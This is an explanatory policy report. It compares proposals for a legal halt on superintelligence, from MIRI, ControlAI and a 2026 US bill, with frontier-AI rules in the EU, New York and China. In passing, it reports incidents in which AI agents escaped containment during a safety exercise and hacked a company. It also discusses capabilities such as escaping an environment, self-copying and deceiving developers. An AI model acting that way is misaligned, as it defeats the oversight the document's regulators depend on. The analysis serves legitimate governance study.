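# Existing frontier AI laws as partial first steps toward a superintelligence halt

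## What a plan to halt superintelligence asks of national law

A superintelligence halt is a proposed legal stop to the development of superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that is substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. No country has enacted one. Campaign groups, researchers and, since September 2026, two members of the US Congress have published plans for it. The plans usually have phases, beginning with national laws and ending with an international agreement. The European Union, China, the US federal government and a few US states have adopted narrower rules for advanced AI, and some of those rules meet part of what a halt would require.

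The case for a halt starts from how developers build AI. An automated process adjusts billions of numerical weights until a model performs well, and nobody can tell from the weights how it will act in unfamiliar conditions. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody therefore knows how to give a superintelligence safe goals, and that a mistake could end in human extinction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, and they admit that a halt would give up useful AI, cede the US lead in the technology and burden industry and financial markets. They think a halt is justified even if the chance of extinction is "only" 10%. A reader who puts the chance far lower, or who expects safety methods to keep pace with capabilities, has much less reason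 to accept these drawbacks.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, has three phases. Phase 0, Safety, consists of national laws and institutions intended to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The second phase is an international system to protect those laws from rivalry between states, and the third is research on powerful AI under human control.

MIRI's plan would require less of national law at first. In the first stage described in MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement, the United States and China jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each starts to track AI chips and research at home. They then give each other advance notice of major training runs, negotiate limits that each can verify, and only after that conclude the full agreement. A country with a good register of its AI chips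 would have done much of the domestic work in MIRI's first stage, but very little of the domestic work in ControlAI's.

### Training compute

All these plans measure AI development by the amount of computing it uses. One FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP used to train the model. These totals are so large that laws state them as powers of ten, where 10^26 is ten times 10^25. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and by 2025 there were about 30, according to MIRI. A related unit, FLOP per second, measures how fast a computer or data centre works.

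Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit training compute instead, because a developer can estimate the size of a run in advance and an inspector can check the estimate. However, any fixed compute limit in law becomes less strict over time, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this requirement falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would, after two years, allow a model as capable as one that needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the limit was set.

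### Registry, licence, prohibition and stop power

Four legal tools recur in the plans, and road traffic has an everyday example of each.

A **registry** is an official record of who holds or builds something. It does not by itself permit or forbid anything. A vehicle registration office, for example, records who owns each car and may fine owners who fail to register, but it does not check whether they can drive.

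A **licence** is permission that a person must get before acting, and that an authority may refuse, attach conditions to or withdraw. For example, a driving examiner can fail a candidate or require them to wear glasses, and a court can take the licence away.

A **prohibition** forbids an activity outright. Nobody can apply for a permit to drive drunk, however good the reasons or the brakes.

A **stop power** lets an authority halt something already under way. A police officer uses one to order a lorry with failing brakes off the road, even if the driver has a licence and the lorry has a number plate. The officer has to come across the lorry first, and an authority without a registry can likewise stop only the activities it happens to find.

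A legal requirement works as a licence if an official may refuse applicants, and as a registry if everyone who fills in the form is accepted, whatever the statute calls it.

### Permission to train

ControlAI has turned the first phase of its plan into briefs for individual governments. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes that countries turn their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, into independent regulators with the power to license. Developers would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP. To get it, they would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system if its risk proves unacceptable. Cloud providers and data centres that run faster than 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and know their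 customers. A third licence, for developers who build applications on a licensed model, would be approved automatically unless the application is significantly more capable than that model.

Scher and colleagues doubt that licensing is enough. A licence assumes an official who can tell a safe application from a dangerous one, and in their view regulators know no better than companies how to align a very capable system with human values. Their draft therefore puts a flat ban on top of a licensed range:

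- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking or telling anybody.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a training run needs approval in advance and stays under monitoring.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.

Existing models get a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of their developers had released the weights publicly. Governments cannot recall downloaded copies, but they can still stop people from making them much more capable.

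Before a training run in the monitored range begins, the country reports it to an international technical body and provides all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from the United States and from China must each approve the run in writing, and either side may refuse or demand changes. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour. It can also grant exceptions, even above the cap, for work such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

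The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, that run would have been a crime in any member country that had written the cap into its criminal law, while under ControlAI's brief it would not even have needed a training licence. Enacted laws set their thresholds at ControlAI's level or higher. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and the California and New York laws start at 10^26, a hundred times MIRI's cap.

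### Chips and research

To enforce a cap on training, authorities need to know where training could happen. Software leaves few traces, but frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips from a handful of suppliers. The MIRI draft therefore requires each country to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 AI chips and move it into a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so nearly all private owners would fall below the threshold.

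The limit of 16 H100s comes from an estimate by Scher and colleagues that, with realistic but optimistic settings, 16 of these chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore reach the monitored range but would hardly be a practical way to break the ban. With the same settings, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in under three hours. ControlAI's compute licence sets a higher threshold, equivalent to roughly 100 H100s when their speed is measured in the usual 16-bit format.

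Countries would have 120 days to consolidate the chips and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers, which they would update at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Owners could keep their chips, though some would have to use them remotely. How well this would work depends on cluster size. Clusters of 100,000 chips are hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find those of 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find clusters of 1,000, and finding those below 100 would probably be quite difficult. The limit of 16 chips is well within the range where detection is least certain.

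The most contentious part of MIRI's draft restricts research. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, dangerous AI could be trained on ever smaller clusters and eventually on ordinary consumer computers, which no government could acceptably monitor. The restrictions cover methods that would greatly raise the abilities of general-purpose models or cut the computing they need, training spread over many sites, and more efficient AI chips and ways to make them. The technical body would review some of this work and ban the rest. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay free. The nearest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea and defend them only as necessary. To check compliance, they propose interviews with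 researchers, protection for whistleblowers, intelligence work and inspections at short notice. They find it somewhat reassuring that few people have the relevant skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands.

The draft agreement would bind companies only through national law. It obliges each state not to permit the forbidden activities within its jurisdiction, and to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the research rules. After ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States similarly needed a 1998 implementation act and Commerce Department regulations to bind American firms. An international halt would still need a registry, a licensing office and a criminal statute in every member country.

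### Banned capabilities and proof of safety

Compute limits would miss a small model that turns out to be dangerous, so ControlAI adds four prohibitions that apply to models of any size. The first three bar developers from building AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI that can escape its designated environment, and AI that improves or develops other AI. The fourth bars anyone from developing or running a system without a safety case, a robust argument for why the system will not use the capabilities that cause concern. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since an authority can keep a model switched off without showing that it is dangerous. The regulator could respond to breaches by withdrawing licences, deleting systems and pursuing developers criminally, and a safety board could order the shutdown of any model or application.

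The proof requirement faces the same difficulty that led MIRI to propose compute limits. A developer who cannot predict a model's capabilities can hardly prove, before training it, what it will not do. In practice, the requirement would either stop all large training runs or depend on how weak an argument the regulator would accept.

The MIRI draft defines superintelligence by the ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no prosecutor could demonstrate in time. To get around this, it presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to create a superintelligence, so prosecutors can establish the offence by counting the operations used in training. Defining superintelligence in a statute without this presumption would be harder.

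### The Sanders-Casar bill

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a proposal in the US Congress to halt superintelligence. They referred to a recent incident in which, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The full bill followed on 23 September.

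The bill proposed by Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of other advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems at or above 10^25 operations, start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has hired all its staff and set out clear rules. From then on, only companies with a charter from that department could develop or sell advanced AI. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who break the law would face up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's outline of the bill, compares this with existing penalties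 for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It also includes a "corporate death penalty", the forced dissolution of a company.

The definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. The outline covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include human-level AI. Stan describes the later text as covering systems that beat humans in most domains or tasks. Under both versions, a system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a seizure of power from humanity.

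Another clause of the bill may matter more in the near term. It lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows any of them, even if it is deployed only inside the developer's own company. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, objects that this outlaws models already in use, citing the sponsors' own press release, which said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. The objection looks sound on the wording. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true of the 10^25 pause, but the precursor clause, as Reason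 describes it, covers any system with a listed trait, whatever its size.

The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, remains a proposal. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described its chances as slim in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' worry, praised them but withheld its endorsement and asked for a more measured approach. The bill lapses if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, AI that designs and builds better AI. Reason points out that the September text uses that term once and never defines it.

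Some in the technology industry object to any mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The bill addresses the objection by directing the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, while the domestic pause runs from the first day.

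### Testing an existing rule

How far a rule goes toward a halt depends on three things. The first is whether it covers development as well as release, since a model can cause harm or help build its successor without ever leaving the company that trained it. The second is whether an authority or the developer decides if work may proceed, and the third is whether that authority can refuse permission.

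ControlAI's training licence and the approval procedure in the MIRI draft meet all three criteria. A duty to notify the government of a training run meets only the first. A permit required only before a model is sold to the public gives an official a veto over the sale but does not restrict training. The Sanders-Casar bill would meet the criteria mainly through the charter, because the final approval that Roll Call describes comes only before public deployment.

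A rule that fails the test can still be worth having. Reporting rules are an example, since officials can't refuse a training run that nobody has reported. A halt needs seven functions, and the veto is mainly part of three of them, which are permitting, stopping and forbidding.

| Function | What a halt needs | What the plans propose |
|---|---|---|
| See | An authority knows who is training what, and where | Advance reports of training runs |
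| Permit | Nobody starts a large run without permission that an authority may refuse | Training licences; written approval by inspectors |
| Set standards | An authority, and not the developer, fixes what is safe enough | Safety cases; a list of approved techniques |
| Warn | News of dangerous abilities or accidents arrives in time to act on it | Monitoring during training; protected channels for whistleblowers |
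| Stop | An authority can halt a run or shut down a model in use | Pause orders; shutdown orders |
| Forbid | Some systems stay illegal whatever the developer offers | A cap on training compute; banned capabilities |
| Control chips | No large cluster operates out of sight | Chip registers; compute licences; monitored facilities |

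## Notification and registration of frontier models in the EU and New York

Two laws require developers of very large models to identify themselves to an authority. The EU's AI Act has required companies to report individual models since August 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require large companies to file a statement about themselves from 1 January 2027. Both requirements can apply while a model is still in development, and neither lets officials reject a developer.

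### The EU procedure

The AI Act's duties fall on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under Article 51, a model becomes a systemic-risk model if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such capabilities once total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

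The procedure, as it stands in the European Commission's *Article 52*, has five steps:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. The notice has to include the information that demonstrates this.
2. With the notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.
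3. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, it rejects it and the model keeps its classification.
4. If the Commission discovers a model that nobody has notified, it may designate the model itself. It may also designate models on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts.
5. The Commission publishes a list of all systemic-risk models and keeps it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information.

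Under this procedure, a provider that notifies the Commission of a model does not have to wait for an answer. It may begin training the same day, or may have begun already. Under EU merger control, by contrast, companies that notify a large takeover generally may not complete it until the Commission has cleared it.

Providers have a fairly narrow right to argue against classification. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a provider can submit evidence that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it generally can't rely on the safety measures it has added. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition until the Commission accepts the argument, so submitting a weak argument doesn't delay them.

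However, the standard is relative to the best models on the market. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, which might include progress by its rivals. The model could then lose its designation without becoming any less dangerous. A halt would need a standard that does not rise as other models improve.

For models below 10^25, the Commission considers factors such as the size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to the recital reproduced in *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the rules. These models are hard to find because their providers don't have to notify anyone. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has to rely on public information, alerts from the panel and people inside the companies,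 for whom it has opened a whistleblower channel.

### When a planned run must be notified

Developers have to reserve chips for a large training run, so they normally know its size well before it ends. The European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total computation before they start a large pre-training run, the long first stage of training. They can base the estimate on the model's design or on the hardware.

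A common rule of thumb for the design method is six operations per parameter (an adjustable weight in the model) per token (a short piece of text). Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. For the hardware method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by their actual speed and the running time. For example, 100,000 H100 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second reach 10^25 FLOP in 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours.

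Suppose a company decides on 1 March to train the 400-billion-parameter model and to start on 1 May. It knows on 1 March that the model will pass the threshold, so its notice is due by 15 March, more than six weeks before training begins. If the company decides and starts on the same day, the notice is due two weeks after the run begins, but on the cluster of 100,000 chips the run would finish in about four days. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by requiring a report and approval before the run begins.

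A model can also cross the threshold because of training added after the original plan. If a developer plans a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then decides to add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The two-week notification period starts when the developer knows that the extra training will happen. The total also includes compute used to generate artificial training data, unless that data is publicly accessible.

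The Commission treats all versions that one provider builds on the same pre-training run as a single model, even if they are sold under different names. A product launched as a new model may therefore need no new notice. If the original model was on the market before 2 August 2025, the product may also have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. Outsiders often can't tell whether a product counts as a new model, because companies keep the necessary technical details private.

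A different company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an openly available model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that limit is 2 × 10^25. Another company could therefore add 1.5 × 10^25 without, as a rule, having to notify anyone, although the additional training alone exceeds the threshold for a new model. The European Commission regards the one-third rule as indicative and may change it. The rule comes from guidelines that are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission's *General FAQ* points out.

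### The public list and the review of the threshold

The Commission does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models. Its page on Article 52, updated to 27 July 2026, includes the duty to publish the list but no link to one. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announced that enforcement would begin on 2 August, mentions a list of more than 180 organisations, but those are the signatories of a voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content. According to an unofficial report, the Commission listed three models in May 2026, but none of the Commission's pages on the procedure confirms this, and it is safer to disregard the report until one does.

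Cornelißen (2026), citing the German technology site heise, reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that in September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU. A complete public list would have answered at least part of that question. But Article 52 does not specify what an entry must contain, so a bare list of model names might be enough. Entries do not have to include the compute used, the stage of training or the location of the chips.

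The AI Office has some unpublished information. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it has received information from providers and held technical talks with them since 2025. It is hard to judge how complete this information is. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information. The Office had no enforcement powers then, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover, which probably gives them more reason to share it.

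A halt depends mainly on what the authorities know, and an unpublished register could give them that information. Companies can also fairly object that publishing an entry for a model still in training would reveal their plans to competitors. However, outside researchers could compare a public list with their own estimates of training compute and point out missing models. Without a list, nobody outside the Commission can check which providers have notified it.

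The 10^25 threshold still applies for now, but it might also change. The European Commission can adjust it without new legislation, and its undated page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which include the new deadlines of July 2026, mention this power but announce no change.

A halt registry would have to lower its compute threshold over time if developers need less compute each year to reach the same abilities. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed falls threefold each year, so a model that needed 10^25 FLOP when the threshold was set would need only about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later. A regulator that wants to concentrate on the few most advanced models would instead raise the threshold as companies buy more chips and more models pass 10^25. But if the EU raised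 its threshold to 10^26, developers would no longer have to notify the Commission of many of the models that a halt is meant to cover.

### New York's disclosure statement

New York amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, S. 8828, replaces the operative article of the 2025 version and moves the start date to 1 January 2027. Section 1428 of the act forbids any large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, "in whole or in part", unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

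The developer files the statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It has to give:

- its identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- its owners, which for a private company means everyone with a stake of 5% or more, now or in the past five years, and for a listed company only those with 50% or more;
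- three contact people, the first of whom answers questions from the office and other government bodies.

The office may require further information. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the model changes ownership or the information changes materially. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details, and divides its running costs among them.

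A developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid costs. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.08% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The attorney general can also sue a large frontier developer that fails to "publish or transmit" a required document, for up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The disclosure statement is probably such a document, although section 1428 uses the word "filed". The drafting is also careless in applying the daily penalty to anyone who develops a "large frontier model", a term the law never defines.

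Section 1428 resembles a licence because it bans companies from developing or releasing a frontier model until they have filed a statement identifying themselves and paid. Unlike a licensing authority, however, the New York office has no grounds to reject a complete statement. It does not assess the model or the company's safety plans, it cannot attach conditions, and it cannot withdraw a statement because a model has turned out to be dangerous. Once a developer has filed and paid, it decides for itself whether to train.

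The office decides what the statement must contain and has general power to make rules, so it could perhaps ask for the size and location of planned training runs. That would make the register much more useful for a halt. But a company that supplied the information would still have met the condition, however alarming its answers. A rule that made filing depend on the office's approval would go beyond the disclosure the legislature provided for, and developers would surely challenge it in court.

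A court might order an unregistered company to stop work, since the RAISE Act leaves remedies under other laws intact, but the company could remove the reason for the order by submitting the form and paying its share. The registration rule makes unregistered development unlawful but gives the state no way to limit what a registered developer builds.

### Five training runs compared

The table below shows how the two laws and the MIRI draft apply to training runs of different sizes, assuming the developer intends to sell the model in the EU and New York and has enough revenue to fall under section 1428. The times are for the cluster of 100,000 H100s described above.

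| Training run (FLOP) | Time needed | EU | New York | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 17 minutes | No notice | No filing | Needs advance approval and monitoring |
| 3 × 10^24 | 8 hours | Technical documentation, but no notice | No filing | Illegal |
| 3 × 10^25 | 3.5 days | Notice to the Commission | No filing | Illegal |
| 3 × 10^26 | 35 days | Notice to the Commission | Developer must have a statement on file | Illegal |
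| 10^27 | 116 days | Notice to the Commission | Developer must have a statement on file | Illegal |

Neither the EU nor New York forbids any of these runs because of its size. New York's statement identifies the company and not its models, so the state would not learn of the two largest runs individually. A developer that filed in January 2027 could train several models with 10^27 FLOP each before its renewal in January 2029 without reporting any of them in the statement, unless the office asks for more information than the law lists.

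Runs between 10^24 and 10^25 would be the biggest problem for a government that wanted to base a halt on EU records. The MIRI draft would make these runs illegal, but the Commission receives no notice of them. MIRI's figures for 2025, 50 to 100 models above 10^24 and about 30 above 10^25, imply that roughly 20 to 70 existing models were in this range. DeepSeek's V3 is one of them.

Later training widens the difference. For example, a company might have a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and add 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. New York's law counts the total, 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model becomes a frontier model and the company has to file. In the EU, it is still the model the company gave notice of earlier, so the company doesn't have to give notice again. The MIRI draft would allow only 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model. The reinforcement learning in this example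 is 300 times that limit.

### Low revenue and internal models

A company can spend billions on training before it earns anything. If a start-up with $5 billion from investors and $50 million in revenue trained a model with 10^27 FLOP in New York, Section 1428 would not apply to it because its revenue is below $500 million. The start-up would still be a frontier developer and would have to report critical safety incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so a company whose revenue passes $500 million in March 2027 does not have to file until January 2028.

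New York's $500 million revenue test selects the wrong companies for a halt, because the danger of a training run does not depend on the developer's revenue the year before. The test may be sensible in a disclosure law, since it spares small firms the paperwork. The EU notification rule has no revenue test. No federal register covers the companies New York leaves out, because President Trump revoked an earlier US duty to report large training runs.

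New York also exempts universities in the state when they do academic AI research, and the research consortium Empire AI. The law's definition of a "person" covers companies, individuals and other nongovernmental bodies, so a government that trained a frontier model itself would not have to file.

Models that companies use only internally are harder to regulate, and they matter greatly for a halt because a company could use one to build its successor. The AI Act covers general-purpose models placed on the EU market. According to the European Commission, internal use counts as placing a model on the market at least when the model is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or when it affects the rights of people there. A US company that uses a model only for its own experiments in the US meets neither condition. A company that has not decided whether to release a model in the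 EU could argue that it is not yet a provider and has nothing to notify.

The rules for counting compute create another gap. Suppose a company trains an internal model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it to write training data for a smaller model, which it sells in the EU. The smaller model takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and generating the data takes another 10^24. Its total is 6 × 10^24, below the threshold, because the Commission does not count the compute that went into the larger model. The company would not have to notify the Commission of the smaller model, even though its training data came from a model that used 30 times the threshold. The Commission could reply that the internal model is "essential" to the product and needs a notice of its own, or it could designate the smaller one. To do either, it would first have to find out how the company produced the data.

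The Commission sometimes learns about tests inside companies. OpenAI told the Commission's AI Office when its models escaped a test environment in July 2026. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider that incident reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

New York's wording is broader, because "develop" includes models that a company never releases. But the RAISE Act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. It would not cover a model trained and used only in Texas, but it would probably cover one that staff in a Manhattan office helped to build. Large developers must also send the New York office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These could alert officials to an unreleased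 model missing from the disclosure statement.

### What a halt registry would add

Both laws rely on companies to report on themselves. A register for a halt would also need to cover the physical equipment, because a developer that intends to break the law will not send a notice. New York requires developers to give the address of every office they have in the state, but not of their data centres. In the EU, a provider's notice must show that a model meets the capability condition, but the provider can do so without stating where the chips are. Under the MIRI draft, countries would register the location, type and number of chips, so an inspector could notice a large cluster whose owner had never reported a training run.

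Article 52 notices also do not have to include training plans. A provider can notify the Commission before training starts that a very large model is coming, but it does not have to submit its training code and data, as the MIRI draft would require, or describe the methods it will use. EU providers must keep technical documentation about how they developed a model and give it to the AI Office on request. That helps an investigator afterwards, but an official deciding whether a run may begin needs the information in advance.

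Inspection would make the declarations more reliable. The AI Office can request information and access to a model, and New York's office can penalise false statements in a disclosure. But the RAISE Act gives New York's office no express right to enter a data centre, and neither registration procedure includes a site visit. To verify that a run used 9 × 10^24 FLOP rather than 2 × 10^25, an inspector would want the cluster's logs and perhaps its electricity records. EU providers already have to document their models' known or estimated energy consumption, which could serve as a rough check. This check would be less useful where the provider has calculated the energy from its own compute figure.

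Finally, governments would have to share the records across borders. The RAISE Act lets New York's office pass incident reports and summaries of internal risk to other government bodies, but does not require it to send anything abroad. Article 52 provides for a public list but not for exchange with regulators outside the EU. Even if the registers worked perfectly, they would be hard to combine, because the EU records models by pre-training run, New York records companies, and China's filing procedure records services offered to the public. The MIRI draft would have every country report the same facts, in FLOP and numbers of chips, to one international body, so that the United States and China could each check that the other was not training a model above the cap.

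## Permission before release and China's model filing

In the EU and New York, officials can learn that a company is building a large model, but the company doesn't need their approval to release it. China requires approval for many products. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment and a government filing. Of the rules now in force, this procedure is the closest to the licence proposed in halt plans. However, it starts when a company wants to launch a service, which may be long after it trained the model.

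### Notice, filing and licence

People use the word "licensing" for three procedures that give officials very different powers.

An authority can refuse a **licence**, such as the one ControlAI proposes for training, whereas a **notice**, such as the EU's, only informs the authority. Licensing laws usually state the grounds for refusal and let the applicant challenge a refusal.

A **filing** is in between. The company submits documents, and the authority enters them in a record and issues a number. Formally, the official only checks that the documents are in order. But if the company can't launch without the number, the official can hold the product back by asking for more documents or another round of tests.

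A filing can block a product as effectively as a licence, but outsiders find it harder to see why one product got through and another did not. Chinese law distinguishes filing from licensing. Article 17 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) covers filing, while under Article 23 companies must obtain an administrative permit wherever another law requires one.

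Article 17 also refers to China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which resemble a licence even less. Under those rules, a company must file its algorithm within ten working days after the service starts, and the authorities have 30 working days to record a complete application. Generative AI services face a stricter procedure, in which the company must show test results before the regulator completes the filing.

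### How a company files a service

Seven Chinese agencies issued the Interim Measures, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A typical filing has six steps:

1. The company works out whether it has to file. The duty covers services for the public in mainland China with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The measures do not define this phrase. A general chatbot almost certainly qualifies, while a tool that removes noise from recordings probably doesn't.
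2. The company assesses the service or hires an outside body to do it. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, requires a separate result and supporting evidence for each provision. The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment sign an in-house report.
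3. The company applies through the internet office of its province or city.
4. The national CAC completes the filing. If a product merely calls a model that another company has already filed, the local office registers the product instead.
5. The CAC publishes the new entries. The company has to display the model's name and its filing or registration number in the product or on its details page.
6. After launch, the company has to explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request, and reassess the service after important updates.

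Companies sometimes file more than once for the same service. In November 2026 Apple completed a filing that extended Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), from the business newspaper Yicai.

Under Article 21 of the measures, a company that launches without filing first faces any penalties in existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, but it does not automatically commit a crime. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it.

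By 31 October 2026 companies had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 748 filed services at the end of 2025, so the regulator completed 497 filings in ten months. The notice leaves out companies that failed or gave up, so nobody outside the government can tell how often the CAC uses its power to hold a service back.

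### What the tests measure

The current test standard is GB/T 45654, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The letters GB/T mark a recommended standard, but according to its introduction, it supports filing and registration. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped draft it alongside universities and state bodies, so some of the largest developers helped set the pass marks for their own models.

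An appendix describes how to test a service:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% free of listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of listed risks |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of listed risks |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of listed risks |
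| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The test questions must cover topics such as China's political system, history and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 15 out of 300.

The questions for the 90% test come from a bank of at least 2,000, which the company builds itself and updates at least monthly. The bank must cover 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", which includes calls to overthrow the state, violence and false information. Nine concern discrimination. Each of these 17 risks needs at least 50 questions. The other 14, which need at least 20 each, are commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful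 answers in sensitive services. The minimums total 1,130 questions, 850 of them about values and discrimination.

None of the 31 risks is loss of human control. Instructions for building a weapon might count as endangering national security, but that is still a test of what a model writes. The standard doesn't test whether a model can break out of its computer environment, copy itself, deceive its developers or speed up AI research, so a model that can do all four could pass if its answers were acceptable.

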